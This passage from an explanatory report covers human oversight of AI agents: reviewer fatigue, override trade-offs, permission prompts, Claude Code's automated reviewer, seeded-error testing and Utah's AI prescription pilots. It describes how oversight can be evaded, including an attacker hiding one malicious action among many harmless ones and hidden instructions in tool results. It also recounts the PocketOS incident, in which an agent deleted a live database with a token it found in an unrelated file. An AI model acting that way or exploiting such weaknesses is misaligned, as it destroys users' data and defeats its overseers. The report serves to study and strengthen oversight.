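| Roles | Choose people who know the task, keep them from benefiting when work is approved, and reward careful review | Incentives can help. The evidence for the rest is indirect |

Two of the monitoring ideas are new. The first is to check whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. However, a reviewer may also ask for less evidence because the agent has started to provide it unprompted. The second is to check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show signs of fatigue. Either check could reveal a problem, but nobody has yet shown that either one predicts missed errors.

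Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools, such as explanations and logs, are necessary, but that no display can make up for a reviewer who is tired or doesn't know the task. The experiments support part of this argument, since several new displays made reviewing faster or more pleasant without making people more accurate. Passi and Singh also want developers to build in points where people can stop and inspect the work, but think the hard part is deciding where to put them.

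Mitchell and colleagues also recommend using several measures together, because no single one is enough. They say breaks, rotation and planted errors can still work when a reviewer's own judgement is failing. This is plausible, but using several measures at once may divide the reviewer's attention. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, answering both sets of questions was more mentally demanding than answering only the ones about assumptions, and didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. The shop should therefore add one measure at a time to Clara's review. Before adding another, it should record the errors she catches, the correct claims she rejects and the minutes she spends.

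## Cutting needless approvals and interventions

A reviewer who keeps such a record may discover that her corrections make the work worse. Suppose an agent sorts 100 new products into the categories on a shop's website and gets 95 right. The reviewer then changes ten. Three of her changes fix errors, two swap one wrong category for another, and five replace a right category with a wrong one. The shop has paid for her time and ends up with 93 products in the right category instead of 95.

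Suppose an agent assigns categories to a shop's 100 products, and the manager changes ten of them. She probably won't notice if her changes make the categories less accurate, because she thinks of all ten as improvements. To find out, a colleague can judge both categories for each of the ten products without knowing who chose which. The other 90 don't need checking, since they are the same with or without her. If the agent was right about five of the ten and the manager about three, her changes left two more products in the wrong category.

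### The break-even error rate

Whether overrides help depends partly on how often the agent is wrong. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for this. Let p be the agent's error rate, r the share of its errors that stepping in fixes, and d the share of right items that stepping in spoils. The share of right items then changes by:

p × r − (1 − p) × d

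This is a gain only if:

p > d / (r + d)

The manager fixes three of five errors (r = 60%) and spoils five of 95 right items (d = 5.3%), so she breaks even when the agent's error rate is about 8%. The actual rate is 5%, so she adds more errors than she removes. If the agent got 20 products wrong, she would fix 12 and spoil about four right ones at the same rates. The same way of reviewing can therefore improve the work of one version of an agent and worsen that of the next.

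The formula counts all errors equally. If each error the manager fixed would have cost $500 and each one she introduced costs $50, her overrides save $1,250, even though fewer products are in the right place.

Vasudev and colleagues tested an AI critic that watched agents and interrupted when it predicted failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. The critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on questions that took several steps to answer, every form of interruption cut one agent's success rate from 64% to below 39%.

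Interrupting helped a little with simulated household chores, at which the agents nearly always failed. The clearest gain was a rise in the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. In a pilot on those chores, interruptions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, interrupting helps only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time, and this agent failed 89% of the time. Agents may respond better to a person who explains what is wrong than to a program's warning. An organisation can check this by running about 50 tasks both with and without the intervention, as Vasudev and colleagues recommend.

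### People who overrule good advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

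The losses came from tasks at which the AI was better than people, where people and AI together performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so they could usually have matched the AI by accepting everything. When they did worse than the AI, their overrides did more harm than good, as did those of the recruiters who worked with an 85% accurate AI.

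Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the manager should override the agent on products she knows well and leave the rest to it.

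Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, and again people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also vary so much that the average is a poor predictor for any particular job.

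Some experiments do find a benefit from combining people and AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, now an old model, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o alone. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, people also did better with its help than on their own, so they weren't just copying its answers.

Feedback may help people judge better when to override an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people got such feedback and with losses when they didn't. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns, but telling the manager which of her ten changes were right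 would take the shop very little effort.

Managers also overrule good advice in real jobs. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at 131 locations, and the people they hired with it stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule the test's recommendation, but those who did so more often ended up with worse hires than managers who had similar applicants and overruled it less. If they had mainly been using information the test didn't capture, their hires should have been better.

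These managers were overruling a job test, not an AI agent, and they weren't randomly assigned to do so. How long people stay is also only one measure of a good hire. But the managers were making real decisions in their own jobs, unlike most participants in the AI experiments.

### Where stepping in helped

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two kinds of involvement on 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the share of correct results for three of the tasks.

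| Task | The agent's weakness | No involvement | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set and change alarms | None in the plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Make two currency exchanges | The plan put both in one step, so the agent made only one | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The plan was right, but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

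Editing the plan helped when the plan was faulty, and checking the steps helped when the agent went wrong while carrying it out. When the plan was right, as with the alarms, editing it made things worse. Across all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% right, and the differences could be due to chance. People who were involved also found the work more demanding and were less confident in the result.

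Most participants missed the faults even though they could have fixed them. He et al. think this was because the plans looked too plausible. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. A better agent leaves people fewer errors to fix and more correct items that their edits could spoil, so the case for routine editing has probably weakened since.

People can also help by supplying something the agent lacks. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the user, played by an AI model, may hold missing information or have to authorise a risky action. Agents that worked with the simulated user as partners completed 8.4 percentage points more tasks on average than they did alone. On tasks that needed authorisation, the share with a safe outcome rose by 26.9 points.

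Giving the user a larger role brought mixed results. In a test with one agent on 145 coding and research tasks, a simulated user volunteered information at a fixed moment. With this change, the user and agent solved 27 tasks they had failed before, but failed 13 they had solved before. Nearly all of the net gain was in coding, while in research they gained eight tasks and lost seven. Real people may help less than the simulated user because they get tired and misremember.

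Even a real error may not require human intervention, because the agent may correct it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and office software in *When to Intervene?*. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) themselves, typically within two or three steps. For example, one agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the mistake, and went back. Someone who stepped in at every error would often have interrupted an agent that was already correcting it.

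Duan and colleagues therefore suggest stepping in when the agent is unlikely to recover. Their best program for predicting this recognised 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents left uncorrected, depending on the agent. They didn't test any interventions, so it's unknown how much stepping in would have helped. Waiting makes sense only while the error is harmless, so a person who sees an agent about to refund the wrong customer should stop it at once.

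### How too many prompts lead to too few checks

People who get too many permission prompts can turn them off and lose the useful ones too. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of command-line users have written standing permissions. According to Anthropic, 5% of those users let the agent run any command, and another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much. In June 2026, the share with standing permissions was growing by about one percentage point a week.

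These figures don't show why people did it. Someone who runs an agent on a disposable copy of a project has little reason to keep the prompts. But Anthropic reports that at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, fatigue with the prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The strictest setting can therefore provide the least oversight, because people turn it off.

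People who leave the prompts on may pay less attention to each one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, let the low-scoring ones run and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was:

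the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring, and until then they catch every dangerous action. With C = 25, their chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

If the guard sends too few actions, it lets dangerous ones run itself. If it sends too many, the reviewer is tired by the time the dangerous ones arrive. The safest setting was therefore in between:

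| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that got through | If the guard sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With C = 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there had been about 100 harmless actions.

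Turan says that this is a simulation and that its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation therefore can't be evidence that real reviewers tire, and the decline among Anthropic's paid testers had other possible explanations. The 64% and 72% are also useless as targets for ordinary work, because two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous. Where nearly every action is harmless, the safest share to send for review is probably far smaller. The model does show that an organisation can't assume more prompts are safer without knowing how its reviewers respond to them.

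### Four ways to ask less often

The best way to cut prompts depends on what the prompts are about, and most organisations will need more than one of these.

| Remedy | Suits | How it goes wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | Actions that are easy to undo | A rule allows far more than its author meant | Rules that cover a whole programming language |
| Restricted environment | Work that needs no live data | People add exceptions until it restricts little | A growing list of exceptions |
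| Batched questions | Decisions that can wait | The agent sits idle or builds on a wrong guess | Answers that arrive too late and force rework |
| Automated reviewer | Frequent actions too varied for rules | It approves harmful actions that look authorised | Harmful approved actions in the logs |

Standing rules are the easiest way to cut needless approvals. An agent can edit files freely if a version control system keeps every earlier copy, because a person can review the changes later and reverse them. The rules should be narrow, for example allowing a program that formats code but not every program written in Python. They can also forbid actions. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it.

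Rules take work to maintain. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, described writing lists of approved commands by hand and watching the software reject combinations of them. People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, each time in the role of a different reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Real people may disagree less, but the potential for disagreement is another reason for a team to agree on its permissions.

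A restricted environment removes the need for most approval prompts, because the agent can do little damage inside it. But many tasks need something from outside. If the refund agent has to contact the bank, the shop must either open a connection or have a person do that part.

Batching works for questions that aren't urgent. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes a company with one human and many agents. A coordinating agent for each area of work collects the other agents' questions in one conversation, and another agent sends a digest each morning of everything that needs a decision. In two weeks, one of the company's products took in 478 sets of code changes. The account shows that batching lets one person direct a lot of work, but it doesn't establish the quality of that work because Groth doesn't report how many changes were faulty.

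The models tested in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked a needless question in 82% to 93% of clear requests, like a request to send the draft addressed to Sam when only one draft is. Collecting these questions into a digest reduces interruptions, but someone still has to answer them, so it would be better to tell the agent when to go ahead without asking. Agents already spend much of their time waiting for people, so questions that hold up valuable work shouldn't wait for a morning digest.

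An automated reviewer can handle actions too varied for fixed rules. It is the most flexible of the four remedies and the hardest to predict. Before Anthropic offered one, a Nuro engineer built a simple version in which a small AI model checked each action, approved the routine 90% and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode combines standing rules with an automated reviewer. Reading files, searching them and editing inside the project folder don't need review, nor do other actions that can't change anything. The reviewer checks most of the rest, including commands, web requests and anything that affects files elsewhere. Auto mode ignores standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

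The reviewer is an AI model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it more carefully. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect the decision. They also don't receive the results of earlier actions, which might contain malicious instructions from a web page. But without those results, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

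When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the run ends instead. Some actions, such as sending passwords to an outside service, are always off limits in auto mode, so a user who wants one has to leave that mode or run the command personally.

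In Anthropic's early tests, the second stage greatly reduced needless interruptions but missed more of the dangerous actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The dangerous ones were real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. There were only 52 of these, so the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

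Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and the reviewer's miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode added.

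Counts of blocked actions are also hard to interpret. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the reviewer is useful. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 harmless actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 9.5%, chance of at least one false block. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure. Examining a sample of the blocked actions would be necessary to find out whether they did.

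### Why 2.4% against 6.3% isn't a fair test

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. One Gusto engineer, for example, uses auto mode for most work but checks every action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do the same, more serious harm will occur under manual approval even if people review well, because that is where the most dangerous work is done.

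The percentages also leave out the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems didn't flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 30 of them with serious harm. If the systems flagged 476 manual sessions and 1,250 auto mode sessions, including all 30 harmful ones in each group, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, as Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the real ones. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm, and its mistakes could affect the comparison too.

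The direction of the result is still believable, since the controlled test with 1,053 paid testers pointed the same way. The session data can't show how much harm a particular team would avoid by switching to auto mode. A team that currently bypasses all checks has the most to gain. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes themselves is compatible with the testers' poor results, because an engineer who turns on manual approval just before changing a live database knows what could go wrong and has only a few prompts to read. Some customers also keep a person involved when the agent communicates with other people. The Nuro engineer reads each code review before the agent sends it to a colleague, and the Garner manager doesn't let auto mode approve emails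 or chat messages. These messages are unlikely to do as much damage as a bad database change, but they can't be taken back once a colleague has read them.

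## Testing the oversight and deciding when to loosen it

An engineer who reads every message before an agent sends it may be stopping mistakes or only delaying the messages. An organisation can tell only if it knows which messages were wrong, including the ones its reviewers approved.

### Planting known errors

The most direct method is to plant some errors. Suppose the online shop adds 50 wrong refund decisions to a month's real ones, and its reviewers reject 35 of them. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. In the same month they also reject 14 of the agent's own wrong decisions. If they catch real errors as often as seeded ones, then:

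real errors ≈ 14 / 0.70 = 20

About six real errors therefore got through. The ends of the interval give estimates of about three and 11, but the true range is a little wider because chance also affects how many real errors the reviewers caught. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to 63–76%.

Someone has to confirm that the 14 rejected decisions really were wrong. If four of those decisions were right, the estimate falls to about 14 real errors in total, of which four got through. The shop would also have found four needless rejections, which seeded errors can't reveal.

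The calculation assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to catch. If the reviewers catch 70% of the seeded errors but only half of the real ones, there were 28 real errors and 14 got through, and the seeded results would not reveal the difference. Invented errors may well be too easy to catch, since people tend to invent the kinds of mistake they already know to look for. It is better to seed the agent's own past mistakes, but these include only the ones somebody noticed.

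### Fictional bombs in airport luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. Maguire and Dunn evaluated the method for the US Federal Aviation Administration in the 1990s, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes more than 20 years of supporting its use on British cabin baggage.

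The best evidence on whether the scores reflect how well officers detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport between 2015 and 2019, by software set to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

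The scores are therefore useful for comparing officers, but too high as estimates of how many real threats they find. Officers found 79% of the items in the covert tests, and a larger share of the projected ones. One reason may be that some projected images look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes a test of 83 officers on 600 images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. The paper estimates that without this flaw, officers at that airport would have missed 12.8% of the projected threats instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but a shop's test cases could easily have a more obvious flaw, such as refunds with order numbers out of sequence.

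Judging one person also takes many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was noise. For scores with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 seeded errors per officer. If Clara reviews 100 refunds a day and 2.9% of them are seeded errors, she will see 100 in about seven weeks and 214 in about 15. The shop's 50 seeded errors are enough to roughly estimate the whole team's catch rate, but not to rank its members.

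There is less evidence that seeding makes people better at finding real threats. It could help, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The officers' scores rose over the four years, but the officers may have learned to recognise the images, and the study had no comparison group. Officers who suspect a bag may also wrongly conclude that it is safe when the software reports that it added no threat. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep the covert tests.

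The closest equivalent with AI output is Anthropic's 2026 test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command. One command per person can measure a group's catch rate, but it can't identify the careful testers or show whether regular seeding would make them more careful. Mitchell and colleagues propose routinely planting errors in agents' output to check reviewers, and testing the agents in a similar way. For instance, someone could delete a file, ask an agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent says it can't.

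### Consent, and keeping planted errors out of real work

Mitchell and colleagues point out that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. The shop should tell Clara that it plants errors, roughly how often, who will see her results and what they may do with them. It should get her agreement before it starts. Only which refunds contain the planted errors has to stay secret. The airport's officers also knew about the monitoring. Clara may review more carefully because she knows about the planted errors, but if the shop keeps planting a few all year, she will normally work that way.

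Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break takes little time, so one miss may be enough to justify it. Retraining needs more evidence, because a reviewer who catches 70% of errors will normally miss three in ten. If pay depends on the score, reviewers have a reason to learn what planted refunds look like and warn one another.

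In the shop's test, the reviewers approved 15 of the 50 planted decisions. Paying those at $200 each would lose the shop $3,000. Airports avoid this problem because the bomb exists only on the screen, and Anthropic avoided it by changing only the text of a prompt. The shop could attach each planted decision to an invented order that its payment system is set to block, test the block first, and account for every planted item at the end of the day.

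If the shop instead alters the agent's decision on a real customer's request, someone must restore the original decision and review it again, as airport officers do with the bag. For actions such as deleting records, the shop should plant errors only in a disposable copy of its system.

### A second reviewer who can't see the first decision

Blind second review doesn't need invented errors. A second person decides a random sample of the same items without knowing what the first person decided, and someone else settles the disagreements. Suppose Clara finds 12 errors in 500 refunds, a colleague finds ten, and eight of these are the same. The colleague found eight of Clara's 12, or two thirds. If he finds two thirds of all errors, there were 15 in total:

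10 / (8/12) = 15

Together they found 14 errors, so there is about one that neither found. This estimate assumes that they miss errors independently. If both rely on the agent's summary, neither will find an error that the summary hides, and the estimate will be too low. The colleague should therefore work from the order and the payment record, preferably without seeing the agent's answer.

The sample also has to include items that the first reviewer approved. A Utah pilot of Doctronic's AI system for renewing existing prescriptions left these out of its second review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The company's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician looked at a case only when the first wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two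 found the renewal appropriate.

The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every renewal and, like the first, questioned 9%. If both had questioned the same 3%, each would have questioned another 6% alone, and only 85% of renewals would have been approved by both. Neither 97% nor 85% is an accuracy rate, since two physicians can agree and be wrong. The state has begun an independent review.

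### Overrides and time per review

Most organisations can count overrides without any extra work, but the count is hard to interpret. Suppose the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and Clara catches 80% of those errors, so she overrides 4% of its decisions and 1% of refunds go out wrong. Some months later she overrides only 2%. If the agent now makes half as many errors, the share of refunds that go out wrong has fallen to 0.5%. If the agent hasn't changed and Clara catches only 40% of its errors, the share has risen to 3%. Her catch rate on seeded errors would show which had happened.

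Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who disagree with the agent less often as its work becomes more complex, or whose reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same. Either pattern could be a sign of fading attention, but a practised reviewer may also be quick and accurate. Some review times are too short for anyone to have read the work, as with the 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna. A long review time is weak evidence of careful reading, because a reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else, or may wait before clicking, knowing they are timed. Review times and disagreement rates are best used to choose which reviews a second person should repeat.

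### Telling the three failures apart

Several of these measures together can help to identify what is wrong:

| Evidence | Over-reliance | Under-investment | Micromanagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Reviewers miss obvious ones even on quiet days | Reviewers miss more on busy days or in unfamiliar work | Reviewers may catch many, but in work where errors do little harm |
| Time per item | Less than they have | All they have, and still too little | More than the possible loss justifies |
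| Overrides, judged blind | Rare | Rare, but mostly right | Common, and often no better than the agent's answer |
| Effect of more time | Little change | Reviewers catch more errors | More changes, few of them useful |
| Where to start | Redesign the review | Add time, skill or authority | Remove checks |

The table lists signs to look for, but no study has tested it as a diagnosis. Checking the row on extra time takes a small experiment. The shop gives a random half of its reviewers twice as long for a few weeks, then compares how many seeded errors each half catches. A team can show signs from two columns at once. For example, reviewers who face hundreds of trivial prompts may waste time on most of them and still approve the dangerous one. The shop should then cut the trivial prompts first, since that takes the least effort, and measure again.

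### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne or anyone under 18. These limits keep the possible harm from an error fairly small, which makes acne a sensible place to try checking the AI's work less.

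The checks loosen in stages:

| Patients | What a physician does | Highest error rate that a clean result leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| Up to about the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | 0.6%, counting both stages |
| Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week | Depends on the size of the sample |

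Accounts differ on whether the second stage ends at the 500th patient or covers 500 more. If it covers 500 more, the 0.6% would fall to 0.5%. The last column uses the rule of three and assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they caught only 70% of errors, as the shop's reviewers did, the 3% would become 4.2%. The company could look for missed errors by having physicians first write their own prescription for some patients.

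Physicians are unlikely to accept every recommendation in the first stage anyway. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If physicians disagree with 4% of recommendations, the chance that they will accept all of the first 100 is only about 2%. Four disagreements would be more typical, and the true disagreement rate could then still be as high as about 9%. Whoever runs such a pilot therefore has to decide beforehand which disagreements count as failures. A disagreement because the physician would have preferred a different cream is less worrying than one because the patient is allergic to the prescribed cream.

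The first 100 patients are also unlikely to reveal rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 will, and a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will. A physician's approval is only a prediction of how the treatment will work. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins, which are better evidence but take time. If 100 patients signed up in the first few days, the pilot could finish its first stage before anyone knew whether the treatments had worked.

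The weekly sample has to be fairly large to be useful. Suppose the AI issues 500 prescriptions a week and gets 2% of them wrong. A physician who reviews 20 at random will find no errors in about two weeks out of three, although around ten patients a week receive the wrong prescription. Reviewing 100 would reduce the share of weeks with no errors found to about one in eight.

Doctronic's pilot has larger stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% in the first stage and 0.3% in the second. The state also requires the company to demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase.

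In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend that pilot. State officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the programme was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. That is evidence that oversight took place, but it doesn't show that the oversight worked. The officials could point to stronger safeguards, such as a risk score for every disagreement between the AI and a physician. They also invited the board to look at how often the two agreed, but a careless physician would agree with the AI more often than a careful one.

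Utah's agreement with Nolla, published as *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output, which makes it harder to leave patients with the loss from an error. Nolla must also follow the oversight methods in its proposal unless the state consents in writing to a change, so it can't drop the weekly sample on its own when the physicians get busy.

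### When to tighten again

Utah can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if the company misses its safety benchmarks. An organisation that runs its own agent can prepare smaller steps, and should write them down before it loosens anything, because a manager who has come to depend on the time saved will find reasons to wait. The shop could restore earlier checks after any of these events:

- **A serious error.** One payment to a stranger's account is enough. People approve that type of refund in advance until someone has found the cause.
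- **A change to the agent or its work.** A new model, new instructions or a new kind of request starts again at the first stage.
- **A fall in the catch rate on seeded errors.** Clean results since the fall are weaker evidence than they looked, so a second person repeats some of those reviews.
- **Missing reviews.** If nobody has checked the weekly sample, the shop treats that week's refunds as unchecked.
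- **Too many errors in the sample.** The shop sets the limit in advance.

Changes to the agent are easy to overlook when they look like improvements. Physicians judged that Doctronic's AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew and passed to them, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be a good idea, but the 91% agreement rate was measured before any such tuning. Similarly, Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to offer the acne treatment to patients from the age of 13, and results from adults would be a poor substitute for a new first stage with these younger patients.

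A limit on errors has to allow for chance. Suppose the shop reviews 100 random refunds a month, expects 1% to be wrong, and restores full review if it finds four or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 1%, the shop would restore full review needlessly in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, it would have about a 74% chance of restoring full review within the first month. With a limit of two errors, the shop would catch the change sooner, but it would also restore full review needlessly in about one month in four.

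The shop should tighten oversight only for the part of the work where the problem arose, and set a condition for removing each added check. If the problem was with French requests, the condition could be 300 of them in a row without an error, which would lower the upper bound on the agent's error rate for French requests to 1%.

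## Investigating an incident in which oversight failed

The shop has to find out which part of its oversight failed before it can tighten the right part. Suppose the refund agent sends $900 to a stranger's bank account after Clara approves the payment. She may never have seen the account number, even though she is the obvious person to blame.

### Four questions for each point on the timeline

The investigator starts by rebuilding the timeline from logs, emails and payment records, and saves copies before anyone restarts the agent or edits its instructions. The timeline should run from the decisions that gave the agent its access, often made months earlier, to the point when the harm stopped growing. The investigator then marks each point at which a person could have prevented or limited the harm, even if nobody was checking at the time, and asks four questions about it.

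| Question | What a "no" points to |
|---|---|
| Was a person there? | Under-investment, if a check at that point would have been worth its cost |
| Could they see the problem in the time they had? | Under-investment, if more time, training or information would have revealed it. Otherwise, a fault that no reviewer could have caught |
| Could they stop it? | Under-investment, if they lacked authority or a way to stop the agent. If the harm was too fast for anyone, the agent needed tighter limits |
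| Did they try to stop it? | Over-reliance |

A signature doesn't prove that anyone meaningfully reviewed a decision, as Cigna's 1.2-second claim reviews showed. If Clara's screen gave only the customer's name and the amount, she couldn't have seen the problem, and the shop should add the account number. If the screen also warned that the account was new, and she had time to read the warning but approved the payment anyway, she over-relied on the agent. If a thief had taken over the customer's email and every detail matched, no reviewer could have caught the fraud, but holding payments to new accounts for three days might have prevented the loss.

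An incident usually has several such points, and the answers differ from one to another. An investigator who examines only the last approval will tend to blame whoever gave it, the outcome Green warned about.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a kind of password for software, to do so, and it found one in an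 unrelated file.

The volume held both the live database and its backups, so PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

| Point | Could a person see the problem? | Could they act? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the token | Not easily, since Railway gave no clear warning of how much it allowed | Yes, by choosing a narrower token, according to Railway |
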